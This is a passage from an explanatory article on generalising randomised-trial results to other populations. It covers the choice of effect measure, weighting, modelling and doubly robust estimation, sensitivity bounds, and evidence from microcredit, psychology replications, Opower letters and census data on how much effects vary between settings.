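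This advantage is smaller than it looks. An official often knows how untreated people in the target fare, and can use that to work out the ratio from the difference. And for yes-or-no outcomes, the difference often depends on the untreated risk. Russian roulette adds almost 17 percentage points to the risk of death among healthy people, but only about 8 in a group where half would die anyway. In such cases, anything that affects people's health moderates the difference, and Colnet and colleagues accept that the risk difference then loses its advantage.

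The odds ratio has a further problem. In an invented trial they describe, a treatment raises the share of people with some outcome from 20 to 60 per cent among women and from 0.6 to 3.5 per cent among men. The odds rise sixfold in each group, but only 3.9-fold in the two groups combined. Statisticians call such a measure non-collapsible, because the overall figure is not a weighted average of the group figures. The overall odds ratio can therefore change with the mix of men and women, even if the odds ratio within each sex is the same everywhere.

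### Hazard ratios

Trials of cancer drugs usually report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which people in the two groups die, counting at each moment only those still alive. It is not collapsible either. *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) traces this to the way deaths change who is left in each group. Suppose a drug halves everyone's risk of dying each year. Half the patients are frail, with an untreated risk of 60 per cent a year, and half are robust, with a risk of 10 per cent:

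| | Die without the drug | Die with the drug | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 35% | 17.5% | 0.50 |
| Second year, among survivors | 25.4% | 15.6% | 0.61 |

The drug works as well in the second year as in the first, but it has kept more frail patients alive, so the surviving treated patients are now frailer on average than the untreated ones. Because the drug and robustness both affect survival, looking only at survivors links the two. In a population with a different share of frail patients, the overall ratio would differ even though the drug did the same for each patient.

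This matters for public spending because health agencies put such ratios into models of whether a drug is worth its price. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) warns that a difference in baseline risk alone can make the overall ratio wrong for the target. Chandler and Ishak (2026), in *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem*, add that adjusting one trial to match another doesn't solve this, since the patients an agency is deciding about may not resemble those in either trial.

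In *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials*, Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2026) simulated a treatment with the same hazard ratio for every kind of patient, in populations with different shares of high-risk patients. The error in the estimated benefit was 0.5 per cent when the risk factors were moderately strong and 12.2 per cent when they were strong. In similar simulations with a constant risk ratio, the error stayed below 1 per cent.

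They then applied a hazard ratio of 0.68 for the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, from a review of 20 trials, to 22,726 younger women in England who had received this kind of treatment. Within 15 years, 18.3 per cent had died of breast cancer. If the ratio held for them, the treatment had lowered their risk by 7.3 percentage points on average, by 4.4 points for women with small tumours and by 12.7 for women with large ones. But cancer in the lymph nodes, a strong risk factor, was more common among the English women (55 per cent of those with a recorded result) than among the women in the trials (44 per cent). Raising the hazard ratio by 0.05 reduced the average benefit to 5.9 points, and lowering it by 0.05 increased the benefit to 9.2. The treatment clearly helped on any of these figures, but the difference would matter to a woman weighing a small benefit against side effects.

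### When only habit supports the choice

Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure*, point out that assuming equal differences between treatments is weaker than assuming equal average outcomes, because equal outcomes imply equal differences but not the reverse. They add that clinical intuition often favours carrying over differences or ratios instead of absolute risks. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help a doctor choose between a difference and a ratio.

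Past studies give only limited help in choosing between a difference and a ratio. Shook-Sa and colleagues cite several in which relative effects varied less than absolute ones, but they also cite a 2024 study that found relative effects often do not carry over between populations with different baseline risks. A doctor who uses the risk ratio because most trials report it is assuming, without knowing, that the treatment rescues a fixed share of patients.

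The case for assuming a constant odds ratio is weaker still. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that knowing what determines each person's response can't justify the assumption, unless the treatment has no effect or the researcher has accounted for so much that every other measure is constant too. A constant odds ratio does suit the usual statistical software, and it never predicts a risk below zero or above 100 per cent, as the other three measures can.

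The choice of measure hardly matters when the untreated risks in the study and the target are close. If 12 per cent of people in the target fell ill without treatment, the four measures would predict between 6 and 7.1 per cent with it. At 40 per cent, the choice can reverse a decision. Suppose the treatment has side effects that make it worthwhile only if it prevents at least 10 cases per 100 people. It would prevent 20 if the risk ratio is constant and 16 if the odds ratio is, but only 5 if the difference is constant and about 3 if the survival ratio is. An official who doesn't know how the treatment works could look for a second trial among people at higher risk. If 30 per cent of its control group fell ill, a constant risk ratio would predict 15 per cent among the treated and a constant difference 25 per cent, a gap large enough for even a trial of moderate size to detect.

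## How is the effect in the target population calculated from trial data?

A researcher with a record for each trial participant can estimate how the effect varies with age, sex, illness and anything else the trial measured, instead of assuming that one difference or one ratio holds for everyone. She then averages the effect over the target population's mix of people. For this she needs the same measurements for a sample of the target population, for instance from a survey or hospital records, but not data on how anyone there responded to the treatment.

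### What the calculation assumes

Let z stand for the measured characteristics, Y₁ for a person's outcome with the treatment and Y₀ for the same person's outcome without it. E stands for an average. The calculation needs three assumptions:

- The trial is valid. Chance decided who got the treatment, and both groups include every kind of participant.
- People with the same z have the same average outcomes in both populations, so that E(Y₁ | z, trial) = E(Y₁ | z, target), and likewise for Y₀.
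- The populations overlap. Every kind of person in the target had some chance of being in the trial, so that P(trial | z) > 0 for every z found in the target.

Good design can make the trial valid, but the researcher can't fully check the assumption that similar people in the trial and the target have similar outcomes, because she has no treated outcomes from the target. The assumption fails if the two populations differ in a moderator that nobody measured. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, note that it can also fail if routine practice departs from the trial's version of the treatment. In Kenya, no amount of data on pupils would have corrected for the change from a charity to a ministry.

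If all three assumptions hold, then

effect in the target = Σ_z [E(Y | treated, z, trial) − E(Y | control, z, trial)] × P*(z)

This is the formula that adjusted the Los Angeles trial results for New York's ages. A selection diagram can show which characteristics z has to include. Researchers can calculate the effect in the target population by modelling the outcome, weighting the participants, or combining the two.

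### Modelling and weighting

Suppose a trial tests a course for people who want to stop smoking. It has 160 younger and 40 older participants, and half of each age group takes the course. With the course, 30 per cent of the younger people and 50 per cent of the older people quit. Without it, 20 per cent of each group quit. On average, the course raises the quit rate in the trial by 14 percentage points. A sample from the target population contains 400 younger and 600 older smokers.

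To model the outcome, the researcher uses the trial data to predict whether someone will quit, given their age and whether they take the course. She then makes two predictions for everyone in the target sample, one with the course and one without, and averages each set. The averages are 42 per cent with the course (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50) and 20 per cent without it, so the effect is 22 percentage points.

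To weight the participants, she combines the two samples and works out each kind of person's odds of belonging to the target instead of the trial:

weight = P(target | z) / P(trial | z)

For younger people the odds are 400 to 160, or 2.5, and for older people they are 600 to 40, or 15. Each older participant therefore stands in for 15 people in the target:

| | Participants | Who quit | Weight | Weighted participants | Weighted number who quit |
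|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course, younger | 80 | 24 | 2.5 | 200 | 60 |
| Course, older | 20 | 10 | 15 | 300 | 150 |
| No course, younger | 80 | 16 | 2.5 | 200 | 40 |
| No course, older | 20 | 4 | 15 | 300 | 60 |

After weighting, 210 of 500 people quit with the course and 100 of 500 without it, so the effect is again 22 points. The large weights make the estimate less precise. By a standard formula, the 100 people who took the course now provide about as much information as 50 equally weighted people would.

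The researcher can find the odds by counting when there are only two age groups, but with a dozen characteristics, many combinations would contain nobody, so she needs a statistical model to estimate the odds.

*Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (Cole and Stuart, 2010) is an early example. It used a 1996 American trial that assigned 577 people with HIV to a powerful new combination of drugs and 579 to a much weaker one, and followed them for 52 weeks. Cole and Stuart estimated what the result implied for people infected with HIV in the United States in 2006, a population described by estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They modelled each participant's chance of being in the trial and weighted by its inverse, which is nearly the same as weighting by the inverse odds when the trial is tiny compared with the target. The estimated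 benefit was about 12 per cent weaker in the target population than in the trial. This estimate is right only if they measured and correctly modelled the moderators that affected who joined the trial.

### Combining the two

Modelling fails if the outcome model is wrong, and weighting fails if the model for the weights is wrong. Researchers can protect themselves against one of these mistakes by starting with the predictions and using the weights to correct them:

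average outcome with treatment in the target = average prediction in the target + weighted average of (actual − predicted) among treated participants

They do the same for the control group and subtract that result from the first. Suppose the researcher leaves age out of her outcome model. It then predicts that 34 per cent of people will quit with the course, whatever their age, which is 4 points too high for younger people and 16 points too low for older people. With the correct weights, the prediction is 8 points too low on average (0.6 × 16 − 0.4 × 4), and adding 8 to 34 gives the right answer, 42 per cent. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each age group, so the correction is zero however she weights them.

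Statisticians call this kind of estimate doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be correct. But if both models leave out age, the correction is zero and the estimate remains 34 per cent. Researchers usually build both models from the same list of characteristics, so an important omission will affect both.

Adding characteristics to the list can make the estimate less precise. Martin, Díaz and Santacatterina (2026), in *Efficient transport and generalization of survival treatment effects*, extend the doubly robust method to outcomes such as the time until a heart attack. They show that if the researcher knows the moderators of the difference in survival, she needs to weight only on those that differ between the populations. Suppose the smoking trial took place mostly in cities, but the course works equally well everywhere. Weighting for where people live would then give the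 few rural participants very large weights without removing any bias. But a researcher who shortens the list may leave out a characteristic that does change the effect, and few trials are large enough to show which ones do.

### People the trial left out

If the smoking trial had excluded older people, there would have been no older participants to weight, and an outcome model would have had to extrapolate their responses from those of younger participants. Such exclusions can be large. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* reports that the entry rules of various HIV trials would have excluded between 28 and 68 per cent of the HIV-positive women in one cohort.

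Suppose a trial excluded 20 per cent of the target population, and the treatment raises the other 80 per cent by 0.10 on an outcome that runs from 0 to 1. The effect on the excluded people could be anything from −1 to 1. The overall effect therefore lies between

0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.12 and 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

A larger trial with the same rules would not narrow this range. If the trial had excluded 68 per cent of the target, the range would be −0.65 to 0.71.

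Data from the target population can narrow this range considerably if nobody there has the treatment yet. If the excluded people's average outcome is 0.3 without the treatment, the treatment can lower that average by at most 0.3 and raise it by at most 0.7. The overall effect then lies between 0.02 and 0.22, so the treatment must help on average, even if it harms everyone the trial excluded.

Researchers look for gaps in the trial's coverage of the target population by comparing participants' estimated chances of taking part with those of people in the target. *Estimating the Effect of a Low Nicotine Standard on Smoking Behavior* (2026), which applies results from trials of low-nicotine cigarettes to American smokers, found that the participants' estimated chances covered the full range found in the target population.

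The overlap check has to cover combinations of characteristics as well as each one separately. In *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025), which uses a trial of medication for opioid addiction, overlap failed for Hispanic women who had used both amphetamines and benzodiazepines. A trial can include many women, many Hispanic people and many users of each drug without including anyone who has all four characteristics.

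When overlap fails, the simplest response is to draw conclusions only about the people the trial covered. Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2025), in *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations*, propose a smaller change to the target. Their weights make the treated and control groups match each other on every characteristic, but match the target only on those where a match is possible. The estimate still holds for the original target if the other characteristics are not moderators; otherwise it holds for a different population.

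Barnard and colleagues use the example of a trial in Camden, New Jersey, of intensive follow-up for patients who are often in hospital. The programme had no effect on readmissions there, and they asked what effect it would have at a health centre in the Midwest. Non-white patients made up 84.9 per cent of the Camden participants but only 13.6 per cent of the Midwestern patients. Ordinary weighting gave an estimated reduction in readmissions within 30 days, while their method gave an estimated increase. Neither estimate was statistically significant, but their method gave a much narrower interval.

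However, their estimate applies to a population that is about 80 per cent non-white. Its racial mix is far closer to Camden's than to the Midwestern health centre's, although they describe the target as only slightly modified. The estimate is more precise partly because the effect is easier to estimate for a population more like Camden's. The health centre can use the estimate only if race does not moderate the effect.

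### Allowing for differences nobody measured

Sometimes a trial measures a moderator that the target population's records leave out. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* presents methods for assessing how much this could matter. In the simplest case, the researcher tries a range of plausible values for the moderator in the target population. Suppose tutoring adds 5 points for pupils with free afternoons and nothing for those with an after-school job, but the town has no record of who works. If an official is confident that between 20 and 50 per cent of pupils have jobs, the average effect is between 2.5 and 4 points.

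The problem is harder when nobody measured the moderator in either population. Asiaee and colleagues set a limit on how much the missing moderator could change the outcomes, so they don't have to describe it. Their limit, Λ (lambda), is the largest factor by which any outcome may be more or less common in the target than among similar trial participants who received the same treatment. If Λ is 1, each outcome is equally common among similar people in both populations. If Λ is 2, any outcome may be anywhere from half as common to twice as common in the target.

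Suppose that after weighting, 60 per cent of treated people and 40 per cent of untreated people recover. If Λ is 1.2, the share of treated people who do not recover could rise from 40 to 48 per cent, which would leave 52 per cent recovering. The share of untreated people who recover could also rise from 40 to 48 per cent. The treatment would then help by only 4 points. Repeating the calculation for other limits gives these ranges:

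| Λ | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 1.2 | 4 points | 33 points |
| 1.25 | 0 points | 36 points |
| 2 | −40 points | 60 points |

Asiaee and colleagues prove that such bounds are sharp, meaning that every effect within them is compatible with the data and the chosen limit. Narrowing them without new data therefore requires another assumption. Without any limit, the bounds can be much wider. In one of their simulations, assuming only that outcomes stay within a fixed range gave an interval more than five times as wide as the one for Λ = 2.

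The researcher can report the tipping point instead of choosing a value for Λ. The tipping point is the smallest Λ at which the effect might be zero, which is 1.25 here. Readers must then judge whether a difference of that size is likely. As a rough guide, Asiaee and colleagues suggest comparing groups within the trial, such as younger and older participants who received the same treatment. If some outcomes are 1.5 times as common in one group as in the other, a tipping point of 1.25 is not very reassuring.

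The bounds may also be too pessimistic, because in the worst case treated people do as badly as the limit allows while untreated people do as well as it allows. Many hidden differences, such as poorer general health, would make both groups do worse, so the effect might change very little.

A larger trial does not solve the problem of a hidden moderator. When Asiaee and colleagues simulated trials with one and increased the number of participants from 200 to 5,000, the usual 95 per cent interval became narrower, but the share of intervals that contained the true effect fell from about 50 per cent to under 10 per cent. Their own bounds contained the true effect almost every time. They have not yet applied the method to a real trial. The bounds also do not allow for sampling error, so a small trial's tipping point is uncertain.

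### Depression after a heart attack

*Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (Zou, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these methods to one trial, CODIACS. The trial recruited 150 US patients with lasting symptoms of depression after a heart attack or unstable angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart). Researchers randomly assigned 73 of them to a depression programme that took account of patients' preferences and 77 to usual care. On a scale from 0 to 63, symptoms fell by 8.3 points in six months with the programme and by 6.1 points with usual care, a benefit of 2.2 points.

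Zou and colleagues took their target populations from All of Us, an American research programme that holds the health records of more than a million people. One group contained 389 patients whose depression began two to six months after the heart problem, as the trial had required. The other had 956 patients whose depression began at any time after two months. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, ethnicity, type of heart problem and use of antidepressants. These are the estimated benefits in points, with 95 per cent intervals:

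| Method | Depression began after 2–6 months | Depression began after 2 months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 3.7 (−0.3 to 7.8) | 3.6 (−0.5 to 7.7) |
| Standard outcome models | 2.6–2.7 (includes zero) | 2.6–2.7 (includes zero) |
| Doubly robust | 5.0 (1.1 to 9.0) | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.8) |
| Zou and colleagues' preferred model | 5.1 (0.4 to 9.8) | 4.9 (0.3 to 9.4) |

The methods' estimates differ by a factor of nearly two, even though they use the same data. The standard outcome models, which add together many small decision trees, tend to smooth away weak moderators and can't continue a trend beyond the participants they were fitted to. Zou and colleagues add a curve that shows how the benefit changes with a person's estimated chance of being in the trial. Beyond the range of the participants, the curve continues as a straight line.

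The trial's subgroup results suggest that the estimates rise because the target group has more of the patients who benefited most. Women gained 4.6 points from the programme and men only 0.6, and women made up 42 per cent of the trial but about 60 per cent of the first target group. Adjusting for sex alone raises the average benefit by about 0.7 points. The trial also had a larger share of Black patients, who did slightly worse with the programme than without it, and a smaller share of patients with the type of heart attack after which the programme seemed to help most. Adjusting separately for race and for type of heart problem adds about 0.9 and 0.6 points. If the three increases can simply be added together, the average benefit is about 4.4 points, close to the higher estimates.

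But these subgroups are small. The trial had only 63 women, and the 4-point gap between women's and men's benefits has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could well be due to chance. The preferred model also predicts the largest benefits for the patients least likely to have been in the trial, for whom it has the least data. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions assume the trend continues beyond the trial's range.

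They also tested how much the result depends on the assumption that similar patients respond alike in both populations. They added a bias that grew as patients became less like the participants, and varied its strength. The estimated benefit reached zero at a strength of 8 in the first target group and 4 in the second. On the same scale, their estimate of how steeply the benefit changes along the curve was about 2, with a standard deviation of 4. A bias well within their model's uncertainty could therefore remove the whole benefit in the second group.

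Agreement with the doubly robust estimate is only partly reassuring. In one simulation by Zou and colleagues, the trial included few people with extreme values of one characteristic, and the doubly robust method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect only 37 per cent of the time. The intervals from their own model contained it about 95 per cent of the time but were more than twice as wide. A clinic has some reason to expect that the programme would help its patients at least as much as it helped the participants. The claim that it would help more than twice as much depends on subgroup differences that 150 patients can't establish.

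### What health agencies do with such estimates

According to *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers’ needs*, researchers should first ask whose decision they want to inform and which people that decision would affect. A national insurer and a single hospital might need different average effects from the same trial.

Agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a drug often meet these methods when no trial has compared two new drugs directly. Suppose one company has tested drug B against an older drug, A, and a rival has tested drug C against A. The first company has its own patients' records but only published averages from the rival's trial. As Chandler and Ishak explain, it can weight its own patients to resemble the rival's, or fit an outcome model for the same purpose. Either method compares B and C among the kind of patients in the rival's trial.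 If the rival did the same calculation, it would compare the drugs among the first company's kind of patients, so the two companies could get different results even if neither had made a mistake.

The agency has to carry the result over a second time to use it for its own country's patients. Chandler and Ishak, who work for a commercial research company, say that official guidance usually justifies this by assuming that the same characteristics change the effects of both new drugs in the same way. For example, if each drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points more in older patients than in younger ones, the difference between the drugs' effects is the same in both groups, so the agency could use the estimate for any mix of ages.

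This works for a difference in blood pressure, but Chandler and Ishak show that it generally fails for overall odds ratios and hazard ratios, because they are not collapsible. They recommend stating which population an estimate applies to, and adjusting the estimate again if the agency's patients differ from that population. An agency can seldom test the assumptions itself, because it rarely has individual records from every trial in the comparison.

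## How much do effects vary between settings, and do the corrections work?

A forecast for a new population is hard to check without running a trial there. But if a treatment has been tested in many places, researchers can check the forecasting methods by setting aside the result from one place, forecasting it from the others, and comparing the two. These checks matter most when effects really differ between places, and the raw results usually overstate those differences.

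### Real differences and chance

Suppose five towns each run a trial of tutoring, and the estimated gains in exam scores are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. Each trial has a standard error of 2 points, so the estimates would differ somewhat even if tutoring worked equally well in every town. The variance of the five estimates is 10. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 4, the square of the standard error. The remaining 6 is an estimate of the variance of the true effects, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

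Statisticians build this reasoning into a hierarchical model, which has two levels:

estimate in a town = true effect there + sampling error

true effect in a town = average effect + local difference

The model also corrects each town's estimate. Sampling error accounts for 4/10 of the variance, so the model moves each estimate 40 per cent of the way towards the average of 4 points. The highest estimate falls from 8 points to 6.4, because the highest result in a group is probably partly due to luck.

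The same data give three different 95 per cent ranges, depending on the question:

| Question | Range |
|---|---|
| What is the effect, if it is the same in every town? | 2.2 to 5.8 points |
| What is the average effect across towns like these? | 1.2 to 6.8 points |
| What will the effect be in the next such town? | −1.5 to 9.5 points |

An official in a sixth town needs the last range, but a simple pooled analysis would give her the first. (The true range is wider still, because five towns give only a rough idea of how much the effects vary.)

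A trial with few participants at each site can miss real differences in effects between sites. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, describes a large American job-training experiment that averaged only 270 people per site. Its analysts could not rule out that the training had the same effect at every site, but with so few people at each one, they could not have ruled out large differences either.

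### Development programmes and microcredit

Vivalt (2020) collected evaluations of development programmes and found that their effects varied widely. According to *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, she reviewed 635 papers with 15,024 estimates for 20 types of programme. Government programmes had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after she adjusted for study size, which fits what happened to Kenya's contract teachers. Accounting for such characteristics reduced the variation appreciably.

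The forum post *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* cites Vivalt's work as finding that, after one study finds a statistically significant benefit, the next has only about a 32 per cent chance of finding one too. It has a 61 per cent chance of finding no significant effect and a 7 per cent chance of finding a significant effect in the opposite direction.

Most of this could happen even if effects did not differ between settings. If a programme worked equally well everywhere, but studies were so small that each had only a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect, two-thirds of repeat studies would find no significant effect. The 7 per cent is harder to explain this way, because a programme that helped equally everywhere would produce a significant harmful result less than 2.5 per cent of the time at the usual threshold. Some of these programmes therefore probably do harm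 in some places or in some versions.

*Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) applied a hierarchical model to household records from seven randomised trials of microcredit, the practice of making small loans to poor people. The trials took place in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines, and the lenders charged from 12 to 100 per cent interest a year. The estimated average effect of access to loans was an increase in business profits of about $7 every two weeks, compared with average profits of $95 in the control groups, but the true average effect could easily be zero.

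Across six outcomes, about 60 per cent of the variation in estimated effects between the trials was sampling error. Meager concludes that effects differ less than earlier researchers thought and that each trial is a reasonable guide to the others. Average household profits and spending in the control groups differed greatly from country to country. Similar effects in such different populations give a lender more reason to expect a similar effect in a new one.

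However, the 60 per cent figure depends on the size of the trials, as Meager acknowledges. If each of the five towns had tested tutoring on four times as many pupils, the standard error would have been 1 point instead of 2. Sampling error would have accounted for 14 per cent of the variance instead of 40, even though the true effects would have varied just as much. A high share of sampling error may mean only that the trials were small.

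Meager's forecast for the next site is more useful to a lender. It gives a 50 per cent chance that the effect on profits will be between zero and $11, a 25 per cent chance that it will be higher, and a 25 per cent chance that it will be negative. Its 95 per cent range is almost three times as wide as the one from an analysis that assumes the same effect everywhere. A lender can't be confident that the loans will raise profits, and they are unlikely to transform borrowers' lives.

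Meager also looked for moderators. Among households that had no business before the loans, the effect on profits was almost exactly zero in every country. Among those that already had one, the effect was larger on average but varied much more. The researchers in India had found a large benefit for these households, while in some other countries the effect was negligible or seemed to be negative. Knowing which households already have a business therefore helps a lender predict which ones will see no change in profits, but not how much loans will change profits for the rest.

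Features of the loans, such as interest rate and size, predicted the differences between countries better than features of the studies did. But with eight features and only seven trials, Meager could rank the features only roughly.

### Psychology experiments with a shared script

In *Many Labs 2*, psychologists repeated 28 published experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. They ran each experiment with about half of their 125 groups of participants. Every laboratory followed the same written procedure, which other experts had reviewed in advance.

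The results varied little between places. For 17 of the 28 effects, the differences were no larger than chance could plausibly produce. The psychologists measured real variation by tau, the standard deviation of an effect's true size across places. Tau was above 0.20, which they call moderate, for only one effect, and around 0.10 for eight others. Results differed little between people who took part online and those in a laboratory, or between people from rich, industrialised Western democracies and people from elsewhere.

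A small tau can still matter if the effect is small too. An effect that averages 0.60 with a tau of 0.10 will be between 0.4 and 0.8 in nearly all places. If it averages 0.15 with the same tau, it will be negative in about one place in 15. In *Many Labs 2*, though, most of the effects that varied were among the largest. An effect that is close to zero everywhere has little room to vary, which may also help explain why the microcredit results were so similar.

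Effects differed much more between the original studies and the repeats than between places. The median effect was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the repeats, and only 15 of the 28 repeats found a significant effect in the original direction. Someone applying a published psychology finding in a new setting should therefore first ask whether the original estimate was correct in any setting.

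The shared script limits what these results can show about policy, because it removed most of the differences in delivery that seem to have mattered in Kenya and Bangladesh. Psychological effects may be unusually stable, or any treatment may look more stable when everyone delivers it the same way.

### Letters about electricity

Allcott studied a treatment that was nearly as uniform but whose effects had larger real differences between sites. The American company Opower worked with electricity suppliers to send customers letters that compared their energy use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized homes and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, 111 randomised trials of the letters had begun, involving 8.6 million households.

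The letters cut electricity use by 1.31 per cent on average, and by between 0.50 and 2.63 per cent at individual sites. The savings had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points across sites, and the average standard error was 0.18 points. Subtracting the square of the standard error from the square of the standard deviation, as in the tutoring example, leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.41 points, so sampling error accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variance between sites.

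By Meager's measure, these trials are much worse guides to one another than the microcredit trials are. Yet an electricity supplier can predict the result more confidently than a lender can, because the letters saved electricity at every site and the true spread was only about a third of the average effect. (The choice of scale mattered here too. Relative to their average, the effects varied 57 per cent more in kilowatt-hours than as percentages of electricity use.)

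Allcott then tested whether the first ten sites could predict the next 101. The conditions were unusually good. The ten trials had 508,000 households spread across the country, and there were records of their homes, incomes and energy use. He adjusted for the characteristics that changed the effect, once by modelling it and once by weighting the households:

| | Average saving |
|---|---|
| First ten sites | 1.7% |
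| Forecast for later sites, after weighting | 1.7% |
| Forecast for later sites, after modelling | 1.9% |
| Actual result at later sites | 1.3% |

Weighting hardly changed the forecast, and modelling made it worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and they made up 36 per cent of homes at the later sites but only 12 per cent at the first ten. The model therefore predicted larger savings at the later sites, but actual savings there were smaller. Allcott also forecast savings for each later site separately and found no correlation between forecasts and results. If the letters went to every household served by a large American supplier, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

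Differences between suppliers explain part of the failure. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the letters early, and their customers responded more strongly. Profit-making suppliers mostly joined later, and their customers responded less. Many suppliers also sent the letters first to their heaviest users, who had the most electricity to save, and later to other customers.

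Savings fell by about 0.17 percentage points for each year later that a site started, and adjusting for the suppliers' characteristics removed just under a third of this decline. Allcott doubts that even 111 trials can give an unbiased forecast for the whole country.

Trials can still be useful. Allcott also estimated the savings at a site without using its control group, by comparing treated households' use before and after the letters began. Those estimates were less accurate than forecasts from trials at other sites.

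### Third children in 61 countries

Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2019), in *From Local to Global*, compared even more places by using a natural experiment in census records. Many parents want at least one boy and one girl, so those whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. In most countries, the sex of the first two is random. The researchers could therefore estimate how having two boys or two girls affected whether parents had a third child in 142 census samples from 61 countries. In 128 of those samples, they could also estimate the effect on whether mothers worked.

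Having two children of the same sex raised the chance of a third by about 4 percentage points on average, but the effect varied greatly across the 142 samples. A standard test of such variation divides each estimate's squared distance from the average by its squared standard error and adds up the results. Sampling error alone would give a total of about 141, but the actual total was 13,998. For the effect on mothers' work, sampling error alone would give about 127 and the actual total was 224, so sampling error could account for over half of that variation.

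The researchers then used each sample to forecast the effect in every other one, adjusting for the women's ages and education and for their husbands' education. When two countries differed by one standard deviation in average education, the forecast was off by about 7 percentage points. When they differed by one standard deviation in national income, it was off by about 8 points, twice the average effect. Forecasts between countries up to about 10,000 kilometres apart were as accurate as forecasts between neighbours.

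Country-level characteristics mattered more than individual ones. Differences between countries in factors such as birth rates, women's ages, income and census year accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the forecast errors that remained after the individual adjustment. Dehejia and colleagues suggest that a 35-year-old woman in a poor country may respond differently from one the same age in a rich country. Weighting by age can't correct for this kind of difference, as Khosrowi objected. Dehejia and colleagues concede that censuses record few individual characteristics, so richer data might have made the individual adjustment look better.

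They also report that the forecasts were right on average when two countries had similar characteristics. This average is weak evidence that individual forecasts were accurate, because every pair of countries appears twice, once in each direction. If Mexico's result is too high for Brazil, then Brazil's is too low for Mexico, so such errors largely cancel, however big they are.

A better test is whether an official could have used earlier censuses to predict later ones. In the 2015 version of the paper, Dehejia and colleagues found that when they extrapolated from all the earlier evidence, the error did not move steadily closer to zero as results accumulated. It did when they used the earlier sample that best matched the target, although the remaining errors were still sizeable compared with the effect. This gives some support to the official advice that Cartwright criticised, to look for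 success in similar settings. But the researchers needed dozens of earlier results to work out which similarities mattered.

### Forecasting one trial from another

A researcher usually has only one trial and wants to predict the result of the next. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested such predictions using two earlier projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same psychology experiments. Together, the projects had 65 sites and 680 studies, counting each experiment at each site as a separate study. For every pair of sites that had run the same experiment, the researchers predicted the effect at one from the results at the other, adjusting for characteristics such as age, sex, education, income and political views. They then checked how often the 95 per cent prediction interval contained the actual result.

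The adjusted 95 per cent intervals contained the result at the new site less than 95 per cent of the time, both with a doubly robust method and with a form of weighting. They sometimes did worse than intervals that ignored the differences between sites. Adjustment did not reliably bring the forecast closer to the result, and it understated the remaining uncertainty.

This is compatible with the small variation in *Many Labs 2*, because even small differences can make a forecast overconfident. Suppose sampling error and real differences between sites each contribute an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. A 95 per cent interval that allows only for sampling error will then contain the result about 83 per cent of the time.

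Jin and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. In welfare-to-work experiments, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10 per cent of the differences between sites. Kern and colleagues (2016) had more encouraging results in another set of trials, where adjusted forecasts were right on average across sites. But Jin and colleagues point out that such forecasts can still be far off at each site.

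They also propose using the measured differences to gauge the size of the hidden ones. They express the gap between two sites on each characteristic in standard deviations, then take the square root of the mean squared gap. Gaps of 0.3 in age and 0.1 in education, for example, give 0.22. In the psychology data, the part of the difference in effects that these characteristics could not explain, measured in its own standard deviations, was usually smaller than this average gap. Intervals that allowed for a hidden difference of up to that size contained the actual result about as often as they should. They were much narrower than intervals based on the worst case, such as those of Asiaee and colleagues.

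The method makes sense if sites differ because of many small accidents, which are as likely to affect hidden characteristics as measured ones. Jin and colleagues warn against relying on it when the differences are deliberate, such as when one study recruits students and another only middle-aged people. Similarly, the early electricity suppliers differed from the later ones because of who wanted the letters, so the measured differences between their customers may be a poor guide to the hidden ones.

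### The places that host studies

All these tests compare only places that have data. A ministry usually wants to know about a place where no study has been done, and such places may differ systematically from those that have been studied. Allcott calls the resulting error site selection bias. A researcher with results from many sites can tolerate local differences if they average out, but they won't if sites with larger effects are more likely to take part.

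Sites that host trials are often unusual. Of the 1,903 microcredit lenders in one international database, about 2 per cent had worked with researchers on a randomised trial. These lenders were older and larger than the others, made smaller loans and spent less per borrower. Researchers approached 200 sites for the job-training experiment, and only 16 eventually agreed. Meager's forecasts apply only to places comparable with the seven she studied, and she leaves policymakers to judge whether their own setting is comparable.

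An operation can have worse results outside the trials that tested it. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear a hardened artery in the neck. They accepted only surgeons who were experienced in the operation and had low death rates. The results were good, and the operation became nearly twice as common. Wennberg and colleagues (1998) later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. Some patients at those hospitals might have done better with drugs.

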